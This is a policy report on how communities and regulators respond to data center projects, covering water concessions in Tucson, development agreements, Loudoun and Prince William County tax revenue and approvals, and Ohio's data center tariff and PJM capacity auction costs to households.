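Replacing the same volume of water somewhere else may not help the people who lose it. Suppose a data center pumps 100 acre-feet a year from its own well, and its owner pays for canal repairs 50 miles away that save 120. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) By volume, the company has replaced more than it used, but the groundwater near its well may fall as fast as it would have without the repairs. A yearly total can also hide heavy use in a dry summer. The canal's owner might have made the repairs anyway, in which case the payment saved no extra water. Even a project that replaced all the water used at the site might not cover the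 water used by the power plants that supply the data center.

Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to take part in the project. The vote denied the data center city water but didn't stop it, because Pima County controlled the zoning and was selling the land. In December, Beale and the county agreed on new terms. The company would cool its equipment with air and a sealed loop of water that it fills once and reuses, and would get its water rights through the state. The sale closed on Christmas Eve, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*.

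The redesign greatly reduced the site's need for water but replaced recycled wastewater with groundwater. Beale expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, or 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. Its permits allow up to 96.5 acre-feet, more than four times the upper estimate. Filling the cooling loop could take another one to three million gallons, and manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years.

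Air cooling often needs more electricity, so Beale eased one objection but risked worsening another, about power use. KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reports that critics were still worried about power use after the project dropped its original cooling plan. By January 2026, the city, local organizers and Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had asked for a rehearing of the project's energy agreement.

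The No Desert Data Center Coalition, which led the campaign against Project Blue, stayed active after winning these concessions on water. It claimed in court that the county had tried to hide the purpose of the rezoning. A judge rejected the claim in the spring of 2026, and the group planned to appeal. By then it had taught its methods to activists elsewhere and joined the fight against another Beale project in nearby Marana, but the council there approved rezoning with no votes against. Beale had changed its design without asking the coalition to sign anything, so the coalition's members gave up nothing by continuing to campaign.

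The city and Beale's contractor argued again over water in the spring. The contractor had got a construction meter from Tucson's utility and trucked city water to the site to control dust. City manager Tim Thomure demanded two acre-feet of water credits in return. The contractor then blamed dust violations on the loss of the meter, and Beale paused site work while it looked for another water source.

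That stopped construction only briefly. By autumn the land was clear, and the developer had drilled its wells. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028, and that public debate has moved on to proposals in Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County.

Tucson's refusal led to better terms, at least on water, though the city had no say in the final deal. It is less clear how firmly the county can enforce its terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews a Pima County data center agreement that also requires air cooling and is probably this one. That agreement leaves community payments to the developer's sole discretion and doesn't let the county ask a court to order the developer to keep its promises.

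### Protection from the next board

Stokes County, a rural Republican county in North Carolina, first approved a data center called Project Delta in January 2026, against the advice of its own planning board. The developer, Engineered Land Solutions, planned to build on 1,845 acres of forest and farmland near Walnut Cove, an area that once held Native American villages and slave plantations. It promised 250 to 500 jobs and up to $40 million a year for the county's tax base. The county's median income is about $46,000.

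Commissioner Sonya Cox voted yes. "Do I want a data center? Not so much," she said, but she wanted what the revenue could bring. Opponents included environmentalists, property owners, Native American groups and descendants of both the area's enslaved people and its plantation owners. They sued, and some commissioners faced primary challengers. In April the board withdrew its approval and restarted the process, according to *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance* (Skibell, 2026).

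The county later rezoned the land again, and opponents challenged that too. The commissioners approved a 15-year agreement with the developer before the court had ruled and two weeks before a new board was due to take office. Residents had asked them to leave the decision to the new board. WHQR's *Stokes County commissioners approve 15-year agreement for Project Delta* reports that the agreement exempts the project from future data center moratoriums and some new county regulations. The county must also help defend the project against legal challenges, while the developer reimburses certain legal fees and pays toward emergency services.

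In Maine, the power line's developer had to spend heavily on construction before it could claim protection from a later change in the law. A contract like the one in Stokes can provide similar protection before construction starts, and it remains in force if voters replace the officials who signed it. Because the county must defend the project, residents who sue the developer may also face opposition from their own government. But the deal may be of little use if the court throws out the rezoning.

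Other developers have asked for the same protection. Lancaster's deal exempts the developer from the coming zoning rules. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances passed after a project's approval don't apply to it unless the developer wants them to. Frederick County, Maryland, would freeze its zoning rules for a data center campus during construction in exchange for more than $110 million. A later board that tried to restrict the project would automatically breach the contract. The money would pay for projects including a $30 million elementary school, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*.

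Frederick residents had tried to put the project's zoning to a vote in November 2026, but Maryland's Supreme Court blocked the referendum. The county then negotiated the freeze. The new school may well please many residents, but the county didn't have to ask them before promising to leave the rules unchanged.

### Counting what follows an offer

Five cases are too few to show how often concessions work, and the best-known datasets don't show it either. Data Center Watch's published totals don't distinguish the projects whose developers had offered concessions. The World Resources Institute keeps a database of dozens of benefit agreements in several industries, but describes it as a record of their type, location and contents.

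Of the ten data center agreements the Federation compared, eight deal with financial contributions, six cover water use and five cover noise. Local governments seem to have found it easier to get money than limits on the nuisances people complain about most. The Federation looked only at places that had reached or nearly reached a deal, which excludes refusals like Delhi Township's, so its comparison doesn't show that officials usually accept.

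A useful count would cover every data center proposal, including those that failed early. It would record what the developer offered, whether the local government could legally refuse, and what had happened to the project and its opponents a year or two later. If it left out whether the government could refuse, readers might conclude that money changed officials' minds in Lancaster and Olyphant, when the fear of getting a data center without any conditions may have mattered more.

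Even then, a simple comparison could make concessions look less effective than they are, because developers have more reason to offer large sums where resistance is strongest. The date of each offer would matter too. Local officials and others told the Federation in 2026 that complaints had shifted over the previous six to twelve months from specific problems, such as noise, to opposition to data centers in general. If so, an offer that would have satisfied a town in 2024 might fail now.

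## Tax revenue and opposition in Northern Virginia

The deals in Lancaster and Olyphant are too recent to show whether payment satisfies a community for long. Loudoun County, Virginia, just west of Washington, D.C., has taxed data centers for nearly 30 years. It now has more than 250, and in November 2026 its supervisors voted to pause new applications. Neighboring Prince William County approved what would have been the largest data center campus in the world, but the project collapsed in July 2026 after its opponents won in court.

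### What Loudoun collects

Internet companies, including AOL, came to Loudoun in the 1990s because of the fiber-optic lines around Washington. In 2000 the county classified data centers as office parks, which let companies build them with little oversight, according to *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*, a Tom's Hardware summary of New York Times reporting.

| Year | Tax revenue from data centers | Share of county revenue | Homeowners' tax rate per $100 of value |
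|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2012 | – | – | $1.285 |
| 2015 | $150 million | – | – |
| Fiscal 2018 | $195 million (all business computer equipment) | – | – |
| Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | – | At least 29% of projected taxes (2023) | $0.98 (2022) |
| 2025 and fiscal 2026 | $1.1 billion | 38% of the General Fund | $0.805 |
| 2026 and fiscal 2027 | About $1.3 billion | 45% of local taxes | $0.805 |

The 38% share and the tax rates for 2012 and 2026 are from Rizer's *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025), a presentation by the county's economic development director. The 2018 figure is from Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*, and those for 2022 and 2023 are from the television station WUSA9. In Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a residents' group calculated the 45% from county data. The $1.3 billion comes from an industry group. The shares are percentages of different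 totals, so they don't form a single series, but the rise is clear.

Rizer calculates that the lower rate saves the owner of an average house, valued at $735,800, about $3,531 a year. This assumes that without data centers the county would still charge its 2012 rate, even though house prices have risen. It could probably have cut the rate somewhat as prices rose, so the true saving is probably smaller. Even half of $3,531 a year would be more than the $1,000 credits in De Soto. The average bill is still about $5,900, and county officials expected it to rise by $141 under the latest budget because of higher property values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

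### Why the revenue depends on new equipment

Virginia counties charge property tax on business equipment as well as on land and buildings. Loudoun charges $4.15 per $100 on data center equipment, more than five times its rate on homes. Data centers hold a lot of expensive equipment, but servers lose value quickly, which shrinks the tax on them.

Suppose the county valued new servers at half their purchase price and took off another tenth of the price each year (an invented schedule). Servers that cost $1 billion would bring in about $21 million in tax in the first year but only $4 million in the fifth, for a total of $62 million. The owner would then replace them and the cycle would start again. If owners instead replaced a fifth of their equipment each year, $1 billion of servers would bring in a steady $12 million a year.

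A county can therefore keep earning from the buildings it already has. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), however, says Loudoun has had to keep approving new ones to sustain its revenue. New approvals are needed for revenue to grow, and they may also be needed to sustain it for a few years after a boom. While a county is adding buildings, its servers are newer than average, so revenue can fall when construction stops even if every owner keeps replacing equipment. Revenue also falls if companies use their servers for longer, as more of them are doing.

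Nearby Stafford County expects a small drop of this kind. It forecasts that revenue from five approved campuses will rise from $5.6 million in fiscal 2026 to $168.4 million in 2034, then dip in 2035 because of depreciation, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026).

Loudoun's forecasts can also be too low. In fiscal 2018 it collected $40 million more in computer equipment tax than it had budgeted. In 2023 the supervisors created a Revenue Stabilization Fund to protect the budget from such swings, and the administrator proposed putting $47.7 million into it for fiscal 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The Loudoun Coalition wants the county to go further by slowing its spending growth and using excess data center revenue to avoid new debt. It calculates that data centers account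 for 69% of tax growth in fiscal 2027.

### What the state gives up

Counties tax the servers every year, but Virginia exempts them from sales tax when companies buy them. The exemption dates from 2010 and covers replacements, so the state forgoes the tax each time an owner buys new servers. Companies have to promise a minimum amount of investment and jobs, but not local support, which Pennsylvania now asks for.

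Data center operators reported that the exemption saved them $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Nobody independently checked these figures. The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group that criticizes the exemption, points out that in 2016 the state expected the exemption to cost $56.6 million in 2021. The savings reported for fiscal 2025 were 34 times that amount.

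The department estimates that the investment from those two years will produce $5.3 billion in taxes by 2029, compared with $3.2 billion in lost sales tax. But $3.6 billion of the new revenue would go to local governments and only $1.7 billion to the state, which would otherwise have received most of the sales tax. Virginians who live far from any data center are therefore helping to pay for Loudoun's low tax rate.

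The estimate also depends on what companies would have done without the exemption. The department assumes that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere, a figure from the legislature's auditors. By the department's own numbers, if more than about 25% would have come anyway, perhaps for the fiber lines, Virginia and its local governments would have collected more tax revenue without the exemption.

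In February 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). Andrews (2026) reports that their compromise in June kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, up to $600 million a year. That would recover just under a third of the exemption's 2025 cost. The exemption runs until 2035, and companies that invest and hire enough can keep it until 2040 or 2050, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

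### Loudoun ends automatic approval

Supervisor Juli Briskman first proposed in 2021 to change where Loudoun County allowed data centers, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. In March 2025 the board ended by-right approval across the county. A new data center now needs a special exception, which only the supervisors can grant (Schneider and Stolley, 2025, *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development*).

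The board exempted projects that were already under way, and 23 of these hadn't been built by September 2026. Briskman and another supervisor, Laura Tekrony, wanted to require hearings and a vote for those too. The board postponed its decision because members worried about lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

Residents were divided. At a town hall in July, some wore shirts that credited data centers with lower taxes and excellent schools. A union representing more than 1,000 electrical workers feared that a pause would cost jobs. Others complained about noise, power lines and buildings too close to homes. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher on a fixed income, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers. That amount is less than half the saving the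 county claims for an average house, but may be close to the true saving.

On November 17, 2026, the supervisors approved the pause. It will last ten months, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*. *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) gives twelve months, the length originally proposed. The county's attorney had advised that an indefinite moratorium would be illegal. Some projects with pending applications may still go ahead after individual review, so the pause will probably affect construction in later years more than in 2027. Developers may challenge the pause in court.

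### The Digital Gateway

In late 2020, landowners around Pageland Lane, a rural road beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, approached Prince William County supervisors about selling to data center developers. Nearly 100 residents eventually signed sale agreements with the developers QTS and Compass, which planned to build 37 data centers in a project called the Digital Gateway. Residents who sold could expect to take the money and move away from buildings that their remaining neighbors would have to live with.

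In November 2022 the board changed the county's comprehensive plan, which guides future zoning, to allow data centers there. The board's chair, Ann Wheeler, supported the project and lost the Democratic primary the next June to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed it and later won the general election. In December 2023, weeks before Jefferson took office, the old board voted 4–3 to rezone the land after a 27-hour hearing.

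Homeowners and the American Battlefield Trust sued and won because the county's newspaper notices were faulty. The county's clerk had failed to confirm an advertisement for the hearing with the Washington Post, so the paper never ran it. Replacement notices began on December 2, but the public couldn't read the proposed ordinances until December 7. A circuit judge declared the rezonings void in August 2025, and the state Court of Appeals agreed in March 2026, according to Potomac Local News' *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* (2026).

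The county had spent over $1.7 million defending its approval. It dropped its appeal in April, and Compass decided to do the same, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). QTS withdrew the last appeal in July, which ended the project.

The rezonings might well have survived if the clerk had confirmed the advertisement, so the ruling isn't evidence that opponents had persuaded the county to give up the revenue. The change to the comprehensive plan remains in force, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), so another developer could try to rezone the same land.

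The board's next decision is better evidence that attitudes had changed. Less than a week after QTS withdrew, supervisors voted 8–0 against Dulles Cloud South, a proposal for nearly twice as much floor space. County staff acknowledged that the project would substantially increase the commercial tax base but recommended rejecting it, partly because of its effects on infrastructure and the area's rural character. Mountain Media News' *Prince William supervisors reject Dulles Cloud South data center proposal* reports that Jefferson worried about putting "all of our eggs in one basket". In September the board also voted unanimously to end automatic approvals, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

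The county was already collecting substantial revenue from data centers when it made these decisions. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) puts the total for that year at $293.7 million, up 77%. According to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, the board raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 for fiscal 2027 and cut the average homeowner's bill by $56. Residents can therefore share in the revenue from existing data centers while fighting the next one. Unlike payments under a community benefits agreement, which are tied to a particular project, this property tax keeps coming whether or not the county approves another data center.

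### Whether the revenue bought acceptance

It is unclear whether tax revenue explains why Loudoun accepted data centers for two decades without much resistance. Some residents still publicly thank the industry for their low taxes. But companies didn't need hearings for projects they could build by right, so people who disliked them had few occasions to object. The revenue also grew about sevenfold between 2015 and 2025, while opposition was increasing. If revenue made residents more accepting, that growth should have reduced opposition, unless residents had come to take low taxes for granted.

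Another possibility is that the money mainly influenced officials, while people near the sites turned against the industry. Briskman said of the county, "We've become addicted to the data centers for their tax revenues". The Digital Gateway vote is also consistent with this, since Prince William's outgoing board approved the project after voters had rejected the board's chair. However, dependence on the revenue didn't prevent Loudoun's supervisors from ending by-right approval or voting for the pause. At most, it may have delayed them and made them more cautious than the supervisors in Prince William, which collects much less from data centers.

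Opposition may also have grown because data centers moved closer to homes. One plaintiff in the Digital Gateway case lived 130 feet from the site. The developers had promised noise limits at residential boundaries, but these didn't apply to construction or emergency generators. Distance probably explains much of who sued and why, but it doesn't explain complaints about electricity bills, which affect people far from any site. Opposition also rose across the United States at about the same time, including in places with no data centers, so some of the change in Northern Virginia may have come from a national shift in opinion.

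Surveys repeated over several years could separate these explanations if they recorded how far each respondent lived from a data center. If distance is the main cause, opinion among people living two miles from a data center should stay about the same, and total opposition should rise only because more people live close to one. If the tax benefit matters most, opposition should rise throughout the county when homeowners' bills go up. If officials depend on the revenue, they should vote against local opinion more often where data centers provide a larger share of the budget.

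County borders offer a cleaner comparison. Dulles South, in Prince William, would have bordered Loudoun, whose residents would have lived near the same buildings but received none of the tax revenue. If people across the county line from such a site are much more hostile to it than people who live equally close in the host county, the revenue probably reduces opposition somewhat.

Stafford could provide a similar test within one county. It has promised Amazon tax refunds until 2051, and supervisors complained that residents would get "almost zero upside" from the sites Amazon uses. Other campuses there don't have this arrangement. But the test would only work if residents knew which sites pay more, and the county puts all the money into the same budget.

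## Ohio's data-center tariff and the regional capacity auctions

Loudoun County keeps the taxes its data centers pay, but the cost of supplying them with electricity is spread across several states. Ratepayers are complaining about that cost, so money should settle their complaint more easily than it would a dislike of AI. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a large-load tariff that makes new data centers pay for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Sixteen months later, the state's consumer advocate was asking federal regulators to stop an auction of power plant capacity because data centers could raise household bills.

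### How a data center can raise other people's bills

One way data centers can raise other customers' bills is through the cost of local grid equipment. A utility builds lines and substations for a new data center and recovers the cost through its rates over several decades. If the data center uses much less power than it asked for, or closes after a few years, its payments won't cover the equipment, and other customers have to make up the difference.

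Data centers also need high-voltage transmission lines, which can cross several states. PJM, which runs the grid and electricity market for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., divides the cost of many of these lines among its utilities. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, filed a complaint with federal regulators in May 2026, which Phillips describes in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. The office says PJM's rules make Marylanders pay $2 billion for transmission projects that data centers made necessary. Few of those data centers are in Maryland. The office says the charges will add about $1.6 billion to Marylanders' bills over ten years.

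New demand can also raise the price of generation. When people use more electricity, more expensive plants have to run, and everyone who buys in that market pays the higher price. PJM also pays power plants in advance for capacity, which is a commitment to be available in a future year. The price of capacity rises when PJM expects demand to outgrow supply. A household can therefore pay more because of a data center three states away, even if nobody has built a new line for it.

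### The terms of AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio delivers electricity to Columbus and large parts of the rest of the state. In March 2023 it stopped signing up new data centers while it studied how to serve an expected 30,000 megawatts (MW) of new demand. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved the company's data center tariff, which set stricter terms for developers, over the objections of many data center companies. The commission also ordered AEP Ohio to end the 28-month moratorium, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

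The table applies the rules in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* to a hypothetical customer that reserves the full 100 MW from the first day but uses only 50 MW. The delivery charge, $10 per kilowatt a month, is an invented rate.

| Clause | Rule | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Applies to new sites and expansions of at least 25 MW, and adds up sites with common owners | The tariff applies |
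| Minimum demand charge | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | Pays for 82.5 MW, or $825,000 a month |
| Build-up period | At most four years, with at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of final capacity reserved in successive years | None |
| Contract term | The build-up period plus eight years, so 12 at most | Eight years |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the term, unless the customer has strong credit and a lot of cash | $39.6 million |
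| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, available only after five years at full capacity | $29.7 million |

The 85% figure caps the minimum charge, and the cap takes effect only for reservations above about 117 MW. Below that, a customer that reserves more than 75 MW pays for at least 57.5 MW plus every megawatt above 75, which comes to 82.5 MW for this 100 MW reservation. The customer's monthly bill is $825,000, compared with $500,000 if it paid only for the 50 MW it used. Under AEP Ohio's previous 65% minimum, the bill would have been $650,000 a month, so the new clause costs this customer an extra $2.1 million a year.

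These charges cover delivery. Ohio lets customers buy the electricity itself from a competing supplier, so a data center that uses half its reserved capacity doesn't have to pay for the unused energy.

A company doesn't have to post collateral if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds more than ten times the required amount in cash. Amazon or Microsoft could probably meet both conditions, but a new developer with one site and no tenant probably couldn't.

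A customer that leaves at the first date allowed saves nothing on minimum charges, because the exit fee equals what it would have owed over the three years left in its initial contract. A customer can also ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but can't profit from the transfer. If it cancels before service starts, or delays the project by more than a year, it has to reimburse everything AEP Ohio spent on construction.

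Together these rules deal fairly well with the local-wires problem. Other customers still bear some risk, because lines and substations often last 40 years or more and a data center can leave after 12. The rules also don't apply to data centers that were already connected or under contract when the tariff took effect, although AEP Ohio says that exemption could change.

### The fall from 30,000 megawatts

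Once the moratorium ended, AEP Ohio asked developers which projects they still wanted to pursue. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* reports that projects totaling about 13,000 MW paid for an engineering study. After seeing the service plans and contracts, developers signed for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original 30,000 MW. AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended.

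Developers dropped out at two points, probably for different reasons. About 17,000 MW of requests disappeared when AEP Ohio required developers to control a specific site and pay for the study. The study fee was at most $100,000, a trivial sum for a data center that may cost billions, so many of those requests probably weren't serious. Some developers may have asked several utilities for power when they needed only one connection, and others may have given up during the moratorium. Another 7,400 MW or so disappeared when developers saw the contracts. The minimum charge, the collateral or a connection date that was too late could have driven away real projects.

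The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members are large electricity users, disputes that there was any drop. Its president called the 30,000 MW figure a "speculative claim to the media" that AEP Ohio had never used for planning, and said the company had not lowered the forecast it gives PJM. If he is right, the tariff hasn't lowered other customers' capacity costs, because PJM buys capacity to meet the forecast, regardless of how many contracts developers sign.

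The manufacturers have also asked the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the tariff. They argue that AEP Ohio had no good evidence for its demand figures and shouldn't be allowed to single out one industry, because it could do the same to others. Their expert witness testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also quotes AEP's parent company telling investors that minimum charges, mostly in Indiana, were increasing its revenue. Minimum charges are meant to do this, but the extra money helps other customers only if regulators use it to reduce their rates.

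Ratepayers in Ohio don't form a single bloc. The manufacturers share households' suspicion that forecasts are inflated, but they sided with the data center companies on the tariff.

Data center demand remains large even with the tariff. Data centers had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before it took effect, and AEP Ohio expects nearly 18,000 MW in total to come online by 2035. The combined demand of all its customers has recently peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW. Less than a third of the contracted data center load falls under the new terms.

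### The argument that new load lowers rates

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, says the tariff will hurt the households it is meant to protect. Prabhakar's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* applies Ramsey pricing, the principle that a utility distorts behavior least when it recovers its fixed costs mainly from customers who won't leave if the price rises. Households rarely move to another state over an electric bill, while a data center company can choose between Ohio, Indiana and Virginia. On this view, AEP Ohio is putting the largest markup on the wrong customers. If they leave, the utility may still build the equipment it planned and charge everyone else for it.

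The principle is about efficiency, and many ratepayers would consider it unfair to be charged more because they can't leave. The prediction also looks weak for local wires, because AEP Ohio now asks data centers to sign contracts and guarantee construction costs before it builds for them.

Prabhakar's comparison with Indiana doesn't support his case much either. AEP's utility there has an 80% minimum charge, and he reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed settlement agreements for large projects in its territory. Companies that accept 80% seem unlikely to leave Ohio over another five percentage points. Some developers may prefer to generate power on their own sites, but they would have reason to do so without the tariff, because Prabhakar estimates that on-site generation takes 12 to 18 months, compared with four to five years for a grid connection.

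He is right on the more general point that a large new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the cost of existing equipment. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and delivers 40 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so each MWh carries $25 of fixed cost. Data centers then add 10 million MWh. If serving them costs another $150 million a year, the average falls to $23. If it costs another $400 million, the average rises to $28. The break-even point is $250 million, or $25 for each added MWh.

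There is some evidence that growth has lowered rates. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average retail electricity prices, after inflation, tended to fall where demand had grown most. However, cheap power may have attracted the new demand, which would produce the same pattern. A state's average price can also fall because its new industrial customers pay low rates, even if other customers don't pay less.

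The study also covers years when many grids had spare capacity. For the year that began in June 2024, PJM had 20.4% more capacity than its expected peak demand, above its target of 17.7%. For the year beginning in June 2028, it has secured only 14.7% more, against a target of 20%. Once spare capacity is gone, new demand requires new plants and raises the price of capacity from existing ones.

### PJM's capacity auctions

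PJM forecasts peak demand for a future "delivery year", which runs from June through May, and adds a reserve for hot days and breakdowns. Power plant owners and customers willing to cut their use in an emergency then offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and normally all sellers in an area receive the same price per megawatt per day. Utilities and retail suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand and pass the cost on to them.

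| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the temporary cap | Total value | Amount the market monitor attributes to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
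| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Prices and totals are from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each total is the amount of capacity multiplied by its price. Customers pay less than the total because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

After the capacity price rose more than ninefold in one auction, PJM and the governors of its states agreed on a temporary price cap and floor, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved. PJM estimates that the cap reduced the total capacity cost for 2028/29 by $13.3 billion. The estimate comes from a simulation that reuses the offers sellers made while they knew about the cap, so the real saving could be different.

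The cap protects ratepayers now, but it may discourage the construction that would eventually bring prices down. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires, even at the maximum price. Only about 525 MW of what it bought came from new plants and upgrades. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new power plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be financially viable.

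### How much of the price is due to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, produced the estimates in the last column by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without existing and forecast data centers. Over four auctions, the difference totals $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges, according to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

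Data centers' share fell from 63% in the first of these auctions to 38% in the latest, although their demand in PJM's forecast grew from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW. The cap is probably the main reason, because it limits the amount that extra demand can add to the total.

This comparison depends on what else would have changed without data centers. PJM would have expected less demand and paid less for capacity, so some old plants might have closed sooner, which would have offset part of the saving. The monitor itself says data centers didn't cause the whole increase. In its *2027 2028 BRA reserve target shortfall report*, PJM blames its first shortage on data centers and supply-chain problems. A New Jersey study, *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), adds that investors are reluctant to build plants because they don't know how much data center demand will appear or how PJM will change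 its rules.

Still, data center demand is large enough to explain the latest shortage. PJM failed to buy 6,831 MW of the capacity it needed, and its forecast included more than three times that much demand from data centers.

AEP Ohio's tariff can do very little about capacity prices. In the July auction every part of PJM paid the same $325, so households in Columbus paid for demand in Virginia as well as in Ohio. A data center that pays for every wire AEP Ohio builds for it still adds to the demand that sets the capacity price. A retail tariff can help indirectly if it makes utilities remove doubtful projects from the forecasts they send to PJM, but the manufacturers say AEP Ohio hasn't done that.

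### What a household pays

Consider a household that draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, when the whole grid is at its peak. PJM multiplies peak demand by 0.9401 to find how much capacity a customer must pay for in 2028/29. The yearly cost is

0.003 × 0.9401 × $325 × 365 ≈ $335

or about $28 a month. At the 2024/25 price the same formula gives about $30 a year. The two aren't strictly comparable, because PJM has since changed how it rates the reliability of plants, but most of the $305 difference is real. Without the cap the household would pay about $571.

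If the monitor's 38% applied evenly, data centers would account for about $128 of the $335. The true amount is probably somewhat lower, because the monitor's $6.3 billion includes what data centers would pay for their own capacity. Those payments could exceed $2 billion if all the forecast demand appears. If it doesn't, other customers will have paid to keep plants available for data centers that nobody built.

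Some published figures are much higher. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) puts the cost at $300 to $400 per household by dividing the $9.3 billion for 2025/26 by the number of households in the region. This overstates households' share, because shops, factories and data centers pay capacity charges too.

Bills have risen roughly in line with the formula. The jump to $269.92 should have added about $21 a month for a household that draws 3 kilowatts. In New Jersey, monthly bills rose by $22.67 to $28.02, and in June 2025 the state's utility board blamed this mainly on capacity prices, according to theenergynewsbeat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* The effect elsewhere depends on when suppliers bought their power and on any credits that regulators order.

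The wholesale cost of power includes energy, capacity and transmission. It rose from $76.16 per MWh in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. Energy accounted for $23.47 of the increase, capacity for $13.22 and transmission for $1.06. Monitoring Analytics calculates that data centers' effect on capacity prices made up $11.11 of the $114.50, or nearly 10%. Data centers also raise energy prices, but this estimate leaves out that effect. They are not responsible for the whole increase, however, because a very expensive January did much to raise the average.

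### New rules in Ohio

Ohio's regulators also tried to keep data centers from raising the default electricity rate, which applies to customers who don't choose a supplier. AEP Ohio buys the power for this default service at auction. If a 100 MW data center could join the service whenever market prices rose, suppliers would have to allow for that risk in their prices, and ordinary customers would pay more. On August 5, 2026, the commission ordered AEP Ohio to require 180 days' notice from any data center that wants to return to the default service. The company must then buy that customer's power separately and charge the data center the full cost (PUCO, 2026).

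The tariff protects households from one kind of cost shift, but suppliers to households and to data centers still compete for the same power in the wholesale market.

Arguments over ordinary bills continued after the data center rules. In April 2026 the commission approved new AEP Ohio rates, including a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers. The company said average bills would fall by more than $1 a month. Maureen Willis, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, said customers would pay more, and the Ohio Environmental Council predicted an increase of up to $10.28 a month by 2028, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*. Part of the disagreement is about timing, because AEP Ohio was reducing bills with refunds it already owed customers.

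### PJM's emergency procurement

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states asked the grid operator to buy power from new plants on 15-year terms by September, and to charge data centers for it (mestes, in *Anatomy of a Delay*). PJM proposed a one-time purchase to fill the 6,831 MW gap, at an average of no more than $555 per MW-day. Buying the full amount at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

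On September 29, a day before bidding was to open, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly because of doubts about who would pay. It worried that PJM's method of dividing the cost could miss new data centers already included in the ordinary forecast, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. The Department of Energy sided with ratepayers in a filing that cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise that large customers will pay for the generation they need. The filing was apparently the department's first of this kind in at least five years, according to Howland (2026) in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*.

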